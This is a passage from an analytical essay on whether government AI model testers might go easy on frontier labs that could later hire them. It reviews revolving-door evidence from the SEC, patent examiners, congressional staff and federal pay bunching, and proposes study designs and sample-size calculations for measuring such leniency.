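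Whether the employer is the regulated company or an adviser to it also matters, but what the employer stood to gain from the official's own decisions is a better guide. A law firm does not pay the damages when its client loses to the SEC, and a tough SEC brings the firm more business. Yet the patent examiners hired by law firms had been lenient, possibly because they had decided cases for the firms they later joined, whereas none of the SEC lawyers had faced the firms that later hired them.

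Officials who test frontier models are in a worse position than Moody's analysts, who were almost four times as likely to move soon to a bank whose products they were not rating as to one whose products they were. There are so few frontier labs that an experienced government tester may have worked on models from every likely employer. Accuracy could still be the best way to get a job, but nearly every decision would also be a chance to please or annoy a potential employer.

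### Which lab posts should reward it

In **model evaluation**, where staff look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, strictness should help an official get hired if it means finding real flaws, because the lab can rerun a government test on its own model to check the result. Harshness for its own sake may not help. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter (2016), in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, found that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. These were promotions within the agency, not outside jobs, but they show that an employer can value accuracy and still dislike bad news. A tester who hopes for an evaluation job at a lab may therefore test thoroughly but report the results in mild terms.

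**Security** posts should reward strictness most reliably. A test attack on a lab's systems either works or fails, so the lab doesn't have to trust the tester's judgement, and a weakness that its own staff miss could do it serious harm. This applies more to people who test defences than to people who write policy about them, even if both have "security" in their job titles. In October 2026 the Chinese news service Cailian Press reported that Thomas Lind, formerly of the Office of the National Cyber Director, had joined OpenAI. He works on cybersecurity and strategic risk, but in the national security policy team.

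When a lab hires for **safety research**, an official's conduct in office should make little difference. The lab can judge ability from the person's papers instead of from how they handled a dispute about testing. A government scientist who mostly does research may also make few decisions that could be strict or lenient. The main exception would be someone who had publicly attacked the lab, since managers might hold that against even an excellent researcher.

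Strictness is most likely to hurt candidates for government relations jobs. Outsiders can't easily check how good someone is at persuading officials, so a lab will rely partly on its own dealings with the person, which favours those who were pleasant and accommodating. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (2026) describes the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, to manage the company's relations with the American and other governments. A friend who heads a conservative think tank recommended him as "open-minded" about the Trump administration's positions. It would be odd to stress a candidate's rigour as a regulator for such a job, unless it had earned them other officials' trust.

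In **public policy**, the effect should depend on which rules the lab wants. Cuéllar had co-led a study that helped shape SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to report on their safety standards and incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill, so support for such a law would hardly count against a candidate there, but it might at a company that had fought it. Strictness itself should therefore have no consistent effect, but agreeing with the employer should help, which would be a case of matching.

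These predictions come from other industries and from what the jobs seem to require. If they are right, an official still deciding between a job in model evaluation and one in government relations would have reason to be rigorous in private and agreeable in public.

### Anthropic and the administration that penalised it

Events in 2026 offer a rough check on whether a lab shuns people from a government that has treated it harshly. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic sued. The June export controls lasted about three weeks, until the company agreed to security commitments. In September, according to Cailian Press, a federal appeals court upheld the designation.

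Sihao Huang joined Anthropic that same month as head of frontier compute strategy. Cailian Press, citing his personal website, says he led the AI team at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and coordinated work on national security, science policy and semiconductors, but it gives no dates for his time there. The article's other example of an Anthropic recruit, Chris Liddell, does not count because he served in Trump's first term and joined the board before either measure. Cuéllar does not count either, because he served in the White House under Barack Obama.

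That leaves one hire. Anthropic gave Huang a senior post six months after the Pentagon's designation and about three months after the export controls, so it evidently does not refuse to employ everyone from an administration that has penalised it. An official who goes easy on a lab only for fear of being shut out along with the rest of the administration is probably worrying too much.

The hire shows that someone from this administration could get an offer from Anthropic, but not how being strict in office affected the chance of one. Huang's old office had no formal power over either measure, and neither Cailian Press nor The Next Web reports that he had any part in them. He might have supported the measures, opposed them or worked on something else, and the public record of his move would look the same.

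His new role also doesn't show why the company hired him. Work on computing strategy could draw on his expertise in semiconductors, but his knowledge of how the White House thinks about chips would be useful too. Michelle Nie Duncan, a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Cailian Press that AI companies had learned the value of good relations with the White House from Anthropic's troubles. If she is right, harsh measures make former officials more attractive to labs regardless of what those officials did in office, even if they argued for leniency.

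## Using changes in post-employment rules as experiments

The studies of patent examiners, SEC lawyers and credit analysts mostly relied on records of who later left and for which employer, so researchers had to separate what officials did to get a job from what made employers want them. A change in the rules on outside jobs can avoid this problem. Suppose a new law makes an industry job less valuable to some officials but not to others in the same office. If the two groups start to behave differently while everyone is still in office, employers' hiring choices can't explain the difference.

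In the simple model of softening, such a law lowers G, the gain from the job, only for officials who cared about the job. Other officials should behave as before.

### The one-year contact ban

Section 207(c) of Title 18 of the US Code bars senior federal employees from contacting their old agency on someone else's behalf to influence an official decision for one year after they leave. The ban covers even matters that arose after they left, and a wilful violation can bring five years in prison. Kalmenovitz and colleagues give the example of an SEC lawyer who joins a law firm. She can't write to SEC staff, sit in on the firm's meetings with them or send comments on a proposed SEC rule. But she can advise colleagues who do these things, and can discuss SEC business with Congress or other agencies. The ban therefore makes the outside job less valuable but doesn't forbid it.

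For most staff, salary determines whether they count as senior and so fall under the ban. The threshold is basic pay of at least 86.5 per cent of level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top appointed officials. In 2021 that was $172,400, excluding bonuses and supplements for expensive cities. An official on $173,000 therefore had to wait a year before telephoning old colleagues, a restriction that did not apply to someone on $172,000. A second rule, against working for foreign entities, applies from the same salary, so its effect cannot be separated from that of the contact ban.

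An official who wants to keep that freedom has a reason to turn down a small raise. If many do so, an unusual number of people will have salaries just below the trigger, a pattern economists call bunching. Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked for it in federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021, which they obtained through freedom of information requests. The data contain 22 million records, each covering one person in one year, although the abstract describes them as 22 million federal employees. The researchers could follow about 2.9 million individuals by name.

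### How to measure a refused raise

For each agency, the researchers counted the staff in each $1,000 pay band within $100,000 of the trigger. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands nearest the trigger, and extended it across the gap to estimate how many people would earn each salary if the ban did not exist. Federal salaries also cluster at the top of each pay grade, where people wait for promotion, and the researchers allowed for those clusters separately.

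They then compared the curve with the real counts. Suppose the curve predicts 20 people in every band, but there are 32 in each of the five bands below the trigger and 8 in each of the five above. The 60 extra people below the trigger match the 60 missing above it. In that case, nobody gave up more than about $5,000, and 60 per cent of those who would have been just above the trigger stayed below it.

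Of the 166 agencies with enough data, 33 showed statistically significant bunching, including the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The Department of Energy also had a small spike below the trigger, but its pay grades fully explained it. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false trigger $20,000 lower, only two agencies appeared to bunch, so chance is unlikely to account for many of the 33.

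In the October 2023 version of their paper, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49 per cent of staff in those agencies respond to the incentive and accept a pay cut of about $6,400 a year, or 7.4 per cent of average pay. In early 2023, their estimates were 32 per cent of staff and 5 per cent of pay, in 13 agencies. Xiao (2025) lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*, and the published estimates may differ again.

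Both headline figures are easy to misread. The researchers estimated the 49 per cent from people whose pay should have put them just above the trigger, then applied it to the whole staff. Only 4.3 per cent of the employees they could follow in these agencies ever had a salary within $5,000 below the trigger, and many of the rest earned far too little for the trigger to matter. The average depends on which large agencies count as bunching, and the Internal Revenue Service supplies nearly half of the records behind it. When the researchers used a slightly more flexible curve, the list of agencies changed and the average fell to 28 per cent.

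The 7.4 per cent figure is the largest raise that anyone refused, $6,400, divided by the agency's average salary. People near the trigger earn about twice that average, so the raise is closer to 3.5 per cent of their pay. The evidence still shows that staff avoid the trigger after these corrections, but it does not show that half of all staff in these agencies are giving up 7.4 per cent of their income.

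They seem to have avoided it by passing up promotions and raises. For each $5,000 closer an employee's pay came to the trigger, the chance of a promotion that year fell by 2.8 percentage points, when the average chance was 9 per cent. Bonuses, which do not count towards the trigger, did not become less common. Over their careers, these employees won nearly 30 per cent more promotions than others with broadly similar pay, so they were not weak performers who had got stuck. Those who left government were also more than twice as likely as comparable leavers to register as lobbyists, the job that the ban hampers most.

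Bunching is good evidence that officials value outside jobs before they have an offer, but it does not show that they believe leniency will help them get one. A strict regulator who planned to become a lobbyist would have the same reason to refuse a raise.

### When the SEC lost its exemption

The SEC provides the best test of whether the ban itself causes bunching. In 2003 the agency was moving to a new pay system whose large raises could have put many staff over the trigger, and it received an exemption from the ban. In 2013 it asked to give up the exemption, and the ban took effect there in April 2014. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found no significant bunching at the SEC from 2003 to 2013 and clear bunching from 2014 to 2021.

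An awkward pay grade or a shortage of senior posts would have produced a cluster in both periods. In 2012 the SEC changed how it set pay for new recruits, but leaving out 2013, the year this change was most likely to affect, made little difference to the results.

Bunching also grew when outside jobs probably became more valuable. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led 25 agencies to write new financial rules, and people who knew those rules would have been useful to banks. The share of these agencies' staff just below the trigger rose by 6 to 10 percentage points compared with other agencies, depending on how wide a band the researchers used. There was no similar rise just above it.

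The researchers used the same SEC reform to study conduct. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar, unaffected group. Both groups were enforcement lawyers with salaries within $5,000 of the trigger between 2010 and 2017. From 2014, only those above the trigger faced the ban. If the prospect of outside work makes lawyers lenient, those above should have become stricter relative to those below. Under the schooling hypothesis, they should have become relatively less strict, because a lawyer with less to gain from outside employers has less reason to impress them.

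Before 2014 the two groups brought enforcement actions at about the same rate. Afterwards the rate was about 35 percentage points higher among lawyers above the trigger. This is a very large difference, as only about a third of the lawyers in the sample brought an action in a typical year. Lawyers above the trigger also became more likely to lead cases, allege fraud and bring cases that the defendant contested. There was no clear change in cases that the SEC settled.

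"Enforced more" here means more than the lawyers' colleagues did. In the researchers' simplest comparison, lawyers above the trigger were about as active after 2014 as before, while the rate among those below it fell by 40 points. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for growth in the group below, which might have lowered that group's rate by spreading the available cases among more lawyers.

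A harder problem is that lawyers could influence which group they were in. The share just below the trigger rose from 64 per cent before the reform to 94 per cent after it. Those who most wanted outside jobs presumably stayed below, so the few left above may have been the most committed to enforcement all along. The published shares imply only 50 or 60 yearly records for the group above the trigger after the reform. The result is fairly good evidence that lawyers who kept their outside options open enforced less than those who did not, but weaker evidence that the ban changed how any particular lawyer enforced.

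### Counting rules across agencies

The paper's other evidence on leniency deserves much less weight. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared the paperwork rules of agencies that bunch with those of agencies that do not. The bunching agencies had 15 per cent fewer rules, or about nine fewer than an average of 60, and companies spent 2.1 million fewer hours a month complying with their rules.

This comparison has no controls, and the agencies differ in many ways besides their staff's interest in outside jobs. For example, the bunching agencies are more independent of the White House, and the industries that lobby them pay better. The 33 agencies include the National Gallery of Art and the US Holocaust Memorial Council, which have little to regulate however strict their staff are. In early 2023, when the researchers counted 13 bunching agencies, the gap was 51 per cent. Because the gap shrank so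 much when the list of agencies changed, it probably reflects which agencies are on the list.

### What a longer ban would do

To estimate the effect of other rules, the researchers built a model of an official who decides whether to refuse a raise. In its simplest form, the largest raise worth refusing, as a share of pay at the trigger, is

λθτ / (r − μ).

For the SEC, the researchers use a yearly chance of an outside offer (λ) of 11.8 per cent, a value of the outside job relative to government pay (θ) of 2.8, a share of outside earnings destroyed by the ban (τ) of 2.9 per cent, a discount rate (r) of 10 per cent and a growth rate of pay (μ) of 1.8 per cent. The result is 11.7 per cent, or about $21,600 at a trigger of $185,000 in 2022 dollars. The researchers chose θ to match the SEC's bunching estimate of $22,000, so the closeness of the two figures does not confirm the model.

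In another version of the model, the official chooses how lenient to be. Leniency raises the official's pay in the outside job, but the official may get caught. In this version, extending the ban to two years reduces leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of people willing to work in government by 0.13 per cent. Abolishing the ban increases leniency by 1.7 per cent and labour supply by about 0.2 per cent.

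One reason for such small effects is that a year is a small part of a career. The model assumes that officials start work at 23 and retire at 65. Someone who leaves after eight years has 34 working years left, so losing one of them costs about 2.9 per cent of future earnings, and losing two costs 5.9 per cent. Officials can also avoid the longer ban, like the shorter one, by refusing a raise. In the model, the largest raise worth refusing almost doubles under the longer ban, and officials who refuse it become more lenient to make up for the lost pay. At the SEC and the Department of Commerce, a two-year ban increases leniency slightly, by 0.4 and 0.3 per cent.

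Labour supply also changes very little, for similar reasons. Only some officials pay attention to outside jobs, and those who do can stay below the threshold that triggers the rule. Based on other studies, the researchers also assumed that the number of people willing to work in government responds only weakly to lifetime pay.

In ProMarket in October 2023, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao suggested that closer supervision would do more. In their model, doubling the chance that lenient officials are caught and reprimanded reduces leniency by 50 per cent and labour supply by 4.1 per cent. But the 50 per cent follows almost directly from the assumption that the expected penalty grows with the square of leniency, which means that doubling the penalty roughly halves the leniency worth risking. The result is close to 50 per cent for every agency, and it uses no data on how often supervisors catch lenient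 officials.

The model infers "leniency" from bunching rather than from a count of lenient decisions. In 19 of the 32 agencies it covers, θ is below 1, meaning that an outside job is worth less than the government one. That is hard to reconcile with officials giving up pay to keep an outside job available. In early 2023 the researchers estimated that doubling the restrictions would cut leniency by 2 per cent and that abolishing them would raise it by almost 3 per cent. The model explains well why a threshold weakens a ban, but its percentages are too uncertain to use as forecasts.

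### Congressional staff who kept their pay down

Staff in Congress have responded to a similar threshold. A rule dating from 1989 barred staff who earned at least 75 per cent of a member's salary ($130,500 since 2009) from contacting their former employers in Congress for a year after leaving. Enforcement was weak, and Congress strengthened the ban in 2007 with the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act, after the scandal over Jack Abramoff, a lobbyist who won over congressional aides with hints of future jobs. The act required officials to tell departing staff whether the ban covered them, and to publish the notices.

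Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* examined the salaries of nearly 60,000 full-time congressional staff from 2001 to 2016. Before the law, the distribution of pay had no break at the threshold. Afterwards, about 18 per cent more staff were paid just below it than just above. The break was larger in the Senate, where the ban covered every Senate office, than in the House, where it covered only the offices the staffer had worked for.

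Congressional offices set pay with few formal rules, so staff can negotiate to stay below a particular figure. One senior staffer told Wirsching about a colleague who turned down a raise and said, "I don't want to get this extra lobbying ban". In the years after the law, 796 people moved from above the threshold to below it, and more than 90 per cent of such moves did not involve a demotion.

These moves seem to have helped staff go into lobbying and bring in more money once there. Staff whose pay dropped below the threshold were two to three percentage points more likely to leave for lobbying within about a year, compared with an average of about 1.5 per cent. At lobbying firms, those who had dropped below it just before leaving brought in an estimated $215,000 in their first year, compared with $98,000 for former staff under the ban. The advantage largely disappeared after the ban would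 have expired, which suggests that clients were paying for immediate access. This result is less certain, because the drop was statistically significant in only some of the later years.

Staff chose whether to cut their pay, so those who did may already have been more eager to lobby or better connected. Wirsching also acknowledges that only a small fraction actively avoided the ban. But the study found the same behaviour in a workforce without civil service pay scales, which makes it less likely that the federal bunching results from those scales. It did not examine whether the staff who kept their pay down had done favours for lobbyists.

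State laws provide more direct evidence about officials' decisions. By March 2025, 39 states had passed revolving-door restrictions, according to a Cato Institute brief. Because they did so at different times, researchers can compare states that had acted with those that had not. Law and Long studied restrictions on public utility commissioners. According to a summary by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, they found that the laws lowered industrial electricity prices for a time but had no effect on prices for households or commercial customers. If commissioners had been keeping prices high to please future employers, prices should have fallen more broadly and for longer. Commissioners under these laws also served shorter terms, possibly because the posts had begun to attract less able people.

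### Whether AI officials fall under the trigger

Most career AI officials in Washington probably earn too little for section 207(c) to apply. The highest basic salary on the General Schedule, the standard civil service pay scale, was $23,000 to $29,000 below the section's salary threshold in the years that Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied, and the supplement for working in Washington does not count toward the threshold. Unless another rule prevented it, an official on that scale could contact former colleagues on the first day at a lab, and would not need to refuse a raise to keep that freedom. A lack of bunching just below the threshold among such staff would therefore not indicate how much they wanted lab jobs.

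The law covers many of the most senior political appointees because of the office they hold, so they cannot escape the ban by taking less pay. Cabinet secretaries such as Lutnick and Bessent face a two-year version of the ban. The officials who could avoid a ban through lower pay are mainly members of the Senior Executive Service and specialists on separate pay scales, whose basic pay could fall on either side of the threshold that triggers it. An agency could keep a specialist below the threshold by paying part of their compensation as a bonus.

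The one-year ban applies to an expert on a two-year contract whose basic pay is above the trigger, just as it does to a career official. But the law exempts "special government employees", a category for part-time and short-term advisers, if they worked fewer than 60 days in their last year. An outside expert who advised a testing body one day a week could therefore join a lab and contact that body at once.

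CAISI is too small for its own bunching estimate. Kalmenovitz and colleagues included only agencies with at least 1,000 yearly records within $100,000 of the trigger and at least 1 per cent of those records above it. Their list of bunching agencies includes the Department of Commerce and four of its units, but not the unit that houses CAISI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Even among officials above the trigger, the ban would affect some lab jobs much more than others. A policy official hired to deal with the Commerce Department couldn't do much of the job for the first year, while a tester hired to attack the lab's own models could start immediately.

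## Designing a test for AI oversight bodies

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that measures whether AI officials go easier on labs that might hire them. The closest work concerns careers or industry influence in general. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* looked at 27 former chief AI officers and found that the post mostly reinforced the careers they already had. This finding concerns their career paths rather than how they treated AI companies. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 paper by Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026), used interviews with policy experts to study regulatory capture in AI and did not compare officials' decisions.

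The Revolving Door Project hopes to extend its tracker through freedom of information requests, but the tracker would still omit officials who stayed in government and what anyone did in office.

### Outcomes that could record leniency

The most useful outcomes to study are decisions that can be traced to a particular official, arose in similar form for several labs, and were recorded at the time.

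The wording of published test reports is the easiest evidence to obtain. A researcher could split each report into separate findings, then record the measured result and the strength of the language for each one. For example, if a model completed six of ten attack tasks, the official still chooses whether to call its ability "limited" or "substantial". Comparing the language used for similar results helps show whether a report is mild because the official was lenient or because the model is safe.

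Few such reports are available to compare. The AI Security Institute listed nearly 100 posts on its blog between February 2024 and October 2026. Judging by their titles and summaries, about eight reported tests of a single developer's models. Four covered Anthropic's models, three OpenAI's, and one the Chinese model Kimi K3.

Readers also can't tell who chose a phrase. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) names more than 40 contributors in alphabetical order. In other cases the labs described the findings themselves. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* directed readers to posts by Anthropic and OpenAI, and NIST, CAISI's parent body, did the same. Scoring the language of those posts would measure the companies' choice of words.

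Drafts would reveal much more. The AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that, before it began work on a model, it approved its experiments and a draft report with the kinds of headline statement it expected to make. If AISI still works this way, each test should leave at least three texts: the plan, the draft written after testing, and the published report. The most informative comparison is between the last draft written before the lab saw the results and the published report.

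A researcher could record whether each change made the text milder, harsher or neither, and note separately whether it corrected a factual error, because labs know their own models well and will sometimes be right to object. Version histories may also show who made a change and who asked for it, unless the team agreed on the text in a meeting and one person typed it in.

However, AISI's plans did not fix the final prompts and settings, so testers still decided how hard to push a model. If they made only a half-hearted attempt to break its safeguards, the report would accurately describe a weak test, and nothing in any draft would look suspicious.

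Delay is simpler to measure. The outcome would be the number of days between when the lab first sees the results and when they are published, minus any period the agreement already allowed. Some delays are justified, for example while a lab repairs a flaw that attackers could use, so the researcher would also need to know the stated reason. Dates are much less sensitive than findings, so an oversight body could release them without revealing anything about how to attack a model.

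Measuring dropped recommendations requires internal documents. The researcher would list every recommendation in the first full draft and check which ones appear in the final version. This method would miss recommendations that an official thought of but never wrote down.

Decisions about further testing are a good addition because they are close to yes-or-no decisions. In 2024 AISI described three levels of testing. The first was automated tests that took a few days. Worrying results were supposed to lead to one or two weeks of more intensive work and then, if necessary, several weeks with outside experts. A researcher could find every result that met the condition for moving up a level and record whether the team moved up. Tight deadlines would explain some failures to move up, so the record should include the planned release date.

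The last outcome to measure is contract terms. A researcher could record how long a lab may review a report, whether it can veto any text, and whether testers get a version of the model without its safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and avoid payments that depend on the outcome of the evaluation, and a researcher could check for these terms too. It also points out that fear of legal liability can lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. It therefore matters whether the contract protects them from being sued, because without that protection they might write mild reports even with no job in prospect.

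Contracts are poor evidence of any one official's conduct, because lawyers, managers and ministers also shape them. The labs also have most of the bargaining power. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies control the terms of outside evaluation whether they invite evaluators in or pay them. Failed negotiations may leave no public trace. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that no one is required to tell Parliament or the public when a lab refuses to give AISI early access. A study of signed agreements would therefore miss an official who held out for better terms and got no agreement.

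### Who could supply the records

Researchers should copy published reports and agreements as soon as they appear. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department removed details of its testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link later led to CAISI's site.

Freedom of information requests work best for staff lists, job titles and dates. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used them to obtain federal payroll records, which include people who stayed in government. Requests for drafts are less promising, because American and British law let agencies withhold commercial secrets and much of their internal discussion.

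Official investigators can see more. The Commerce Department's inspector general has the right to examine the department's records, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. In Britain, the National Audit Office has access to departments' papers, and parliamentary committees can call for documents and question officials. None of them would need to publish the test results. An inspector could have staff score the drafts in a secure room and release only the scores.

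AISI may already have records that link staff to decisions. In 2024 it said it divided staff into groups with different levels of access to sensitive tests and kept a list of names for each group. These lists could partly serve the same purpose as examiners' names in the patent study, though being on a list does not show that someone influenced the report.

### Sorting officials into groups

The basic test compares officials who later join a frontier lab with colleagues who stay. People who leave for other employers should form a third group, to help separate the effects of a lab job from those of leaving. Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start a nonprofit research organisation. He would belong in the third group, although he planned to keep advising AISI.

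Some people fit two groups at once, as Paul Christiano did when he joined OpenAI's board while still a government adviser. Before looking at any outcomes, the researcher should decide whether board seats count as lab jobs and which date counts as the exit.

Some officials who stayed will also have wanted lab jobs. A confidential yearly question about where officials expect to work next would help identify them, if officials trusted the people asking.

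### Six designs and what they predict

The three explanations lead to different predictions in most of the designs below. "Milder" means milder than the test results justify, on any of the outcomes above.

| Design | Softening | Schooling | Matching | Result against softening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months before exit | Milder towards the future employer as exit approaches | More rigorous towards every lab | Equally mild throughout | No change, or stricter |
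| Labs that are hiring and labs that are not | Milder towards a lab while it is hiring people like the official | More rigorous when any lab is hiring | No link with hiring | Treatment does not follow vacancies |
| Share-offering announcement | Officials with good prospects become milder towards that lab | The same officials become more rigorous | No change | No change, or stricter |
| Change in ethics rules | Officials under a tighter rule become stricter | Their extra effort fades | No change in the same people | No change, or milder |
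| Blind second reading | Original report milder than the blind one, mainly for likely employers | Original at least as severe | Original milder for labs the official admires | No gap, or the same gap whatever the official's prospects |
| Survey experiment | Milder after reading about a lab job | More severe or more thorough | No difference | No difference, or more severe |

"No change" counts against softening only if the study was large enough to find a change.

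#### Conduct in the months before exit

A researcher compares an official's decisions in, for example, their last six months in office with their earlier ones. Colleagues who worked on the same labs in the same months but stayed in office show what would have happened anyway. This comparison group is essential at AISI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that AISI's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, so an official whose reports changed tone during that time may only have been following new instructions.

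Katic and Kim's study of crop approvals provides some precedent for the timing. The disputed finding about the Federal Communications Commission is a rough guide to the size of effect to look for. Charles-Cadogan quotes a 2006 review by Dal Bó that put the rise in commissioners' support for industry in their last year at nearly 11 per cent.

American officials negotiating for a job generally have to recuse themselves from matters that affect the possible employer, so their final weeks in office may contain no decisions about that lab. The six months should therefore end on the date of recusal, not on the last day in office. Otherwise a researcher could take the lack of decisions as evidence that the official was not lenient.

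#### Labs that are hiring and labs that are not

Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners were most lenient in years when firms were hiring, and a similar comparison might work for labs. Archived copies of the labs' careers pages would show how many jobs each lab advertised each month, and for what kind of work. The researcher would then compare how the same official treated two labs in the same quarter, one with many suitable vacancies and one with few.

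The Revolving Door Project's totals for each lab can't replace vacancy records, because a serving official would have reacted to the jobs on offer at the time.

A lab that is recruiting safety staff may also be getting safer, in which case it deserves a milder report. The researcher can check for this by comparing adverts for model testers with adverts for sales staff. If the prospect of a job softens government testers' reports, those reports should become milder when the lab advertises for model testers but not when it advertises for sales staff. If they become milder when the lab recruits salespeople, something else about a growing company is probably responsible.

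Reports on a lab that officials would never join are an imperfect comparison, because they may differ for reasons unrelated to careers. Few British or American testers can expect a job at the Chinese lab that makes Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI assessed together in July 2026. But their governments also regard China as a rival, and that could make reports on Kimi K3 harsher.

#### A share offering as a jump in the value of lab jobs

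Anthropic's listing in November 2026 would be a natural event to study, and OpenAI's may follow. Google DeepMind can serve as the comparison because its parent company has been publicly traded for many years. If job prospects soften officials' conduct, officials with good prospects at Anthropic should become milder towards it than towards DeepMind after the listing, and some of this effect should disappear when the shares fall.

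This is probably the weakest of the six designs. The listing may have changed what officials believed about lab pay more than it changed the pay offered to new recruits.

The timing is also unclear, because people expect a listing long before it happens. In June, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, already described the company's recruitment as preparation for its share offering. An official who read such articles might have changed their conduct months before any formal announcement. The researcher should therefore examine several dates and check whether treatment of the lab was already changing before the earliest one.

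At nearly the same time, in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI responded to public and political pressure by committing to give independent evaluators privileges like those of employees. If reports on Anthropic changed that autumn, better access could be the reason. One or two listings are too few to separate these causes reliably.

#### A change in ethics rules

When a new rule restricts lab jobs for some officials but not others, researchers can compare how the two groups' conduct changes. The main danger, as the SEC reform showed, is that people move to whichever side of a pay threshold suits them. Researchers can reduce this danger by grouping officials according to what they earned a year before the rule was announced, and keeping them in those groups even if their pay later changes.

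The design works only if the rule covers enough AI officials, and many of them earn too little for the existing rule to apply. A rule that covered a whole testing body would leave no uncovered colleagues for comparison. The next best comparison would then be a similar body in another country, whose staff test many of the same models.

#### A blind second reading

In a blind second reading, independent experts receive the raw results of an old test without the names of the lab, model or officials. They rate how serious the findings are, and the researcher compares their ratings with the original report. AISI could prepare such material fairly easily, because in 2024 it used separate code names for each main company and each pre-release test.

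The experts must not be hoping for lab jobs, which rules out many of the best qualified people. The most likely candidates are retired specialists and academics who agree not to work for a lab for some years. The experts may recognise a model from its style, so the researcher should ask them to guess which lab made it and check whether the result holds among those who guessed wrong.

An official who sincerely admires a lab may write a milder report than a blind reader would, so a gap between their reports could reflect matching rather than softening. The test is whether the gap is larger for officials with better job prospects at that lab. Ideally the researcher would also know what each official thought of the lab before a job there became possible.

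Blinded readers can judge only the tests that were run, so they would not catch an official who left out the experiment most likely to embarrass the lab.

#### A survey experiment

A survey experiment is the only one of these designs in which the researcher controls who has a job prospect. Half the officials, chosen at random, first read about a realistic job at an AI lab. The other half read about a job with the same salary at an employer that does not build AI models, so that any difference between the groups is not just a reaction to thinking about money. All the officials then read the same invented findings about the lab and decide how severely to describe them, whether to order more tests and how long to give the company before publication.

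*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives pay figures that would make the job believable. Senior technical experts at the European offices of leading AI companies can earn $241,000 to $422,000, and in some posts more than $724,000, before equity.

Since chance decides who reads about the lab job, admirers and critics of the lab should be about equally common in both groups, so matching alone would produce no difference between them. But officials know they are in a study with nothing at stake, and a paragraph about an imaginary job may affect them much less than months of hoping for a real one. A clear difference would show that the thought of a lab job can alter an official's judgement, though not how often it does so at work. Finding no difference would be only mild evidence against softening.

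A researcher with a small budget should start with the survey experiment and the blind reading, since both can be done without waiting for officials to leave. The study of how officials act before they leave would take years, but it depends on drafts, dates and access lists that testing bodies would have to start keeping now.

### How many officials a study would need

Suppose a study has 30 officials who later joined labs and 120 who stayed, and records one yes-or-no decision for each, such as whether the official gave the company extra time. The smallest gap that it could reliably detect is

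2.8 × √[p(1 − p) × (1/30 + 1/120)],

where p is the share of officials who say yes. The 2.8 comes from the usual standards of 80 per cent power and 5 per cent significance. If p is about one half, the answer is 29 percentage points. Stayers might give extra time in 50 per cent of cases, for example, and future lab employees would have to do so in 79 per cent before the study could be relied on to notice.

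Few people would expect an effect that large. The effect among patent examiners was about 8.5 to 12 points. With ten independent decisions from each official, the smallest detectable gap falls to 9 points, close to the patent effect. But one person's decisions are not independent. An official who gives one company extra time probably does the same for others, so the tenth decision adds less information than the first.

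Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one decision reveals nothing about the same person's other decisions, and 1 if the person always decides the same way. With m decisions each, the detectable gap is the 29 points multiplied by

√[(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m].

| Correlation between one person's decisions | Detectable gap, 10 decisions each | Detectable gap, 50 decisions each |
|---|---|---|
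| 0 | 9 points | 4 points |
| 0.1 | 12 points | 10 points |
| 0.2 | 15 points | 13 points |
| 0.5 | 21 points | 20 points |

At a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of decisions would not bring the gap below about 13 points, because the study still has only 150 people.

Comparing how each official treats one lab with how the same official treats others avoids this limit, because it cancels out the official's general generosity. Suppose half of each official's decisions concern the lab that might hire them, stayers provide a comparison for the same lab, and the correlation is again 0.2. The smallest detectable gap would then be about 16 points with ten decisions per official and about 7 points with 50. These figures assume that softening is equally strong in everyone who softens, so the real requirements would be somewhat higher.

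Small decisions are therefore useful to study. A testing body publishes only a few reports on named labs in a year, but each one may involve dozens of edits, deadlines and choices about further tests. Ratings on a scale also contain more information than yes-or-no answers. With one rating from each official, the study could detect a gap of about 0.57 standard deviations, or about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale if the standard deviation is two points.

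Joint authorship makes the effect much harder to detect. Suppose five people have an equal say in a report, and one of them has become 10 percentage points more likely to choose the milder option. The team then becomes only about 2 points more likely to choose it. Detecting an effect one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many decisions, so it matters a great deal whether the records identify who made each change.

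Finding 30 people who left for labs may be the hardest part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, and CAISI has substantially fewer resources. If, say, five people a year left AISI for frontier labs, it would take six years to reach 30. Drawing on testing bodies in several countries would be quicker, but the researcher would have to account for their different rules and powers.

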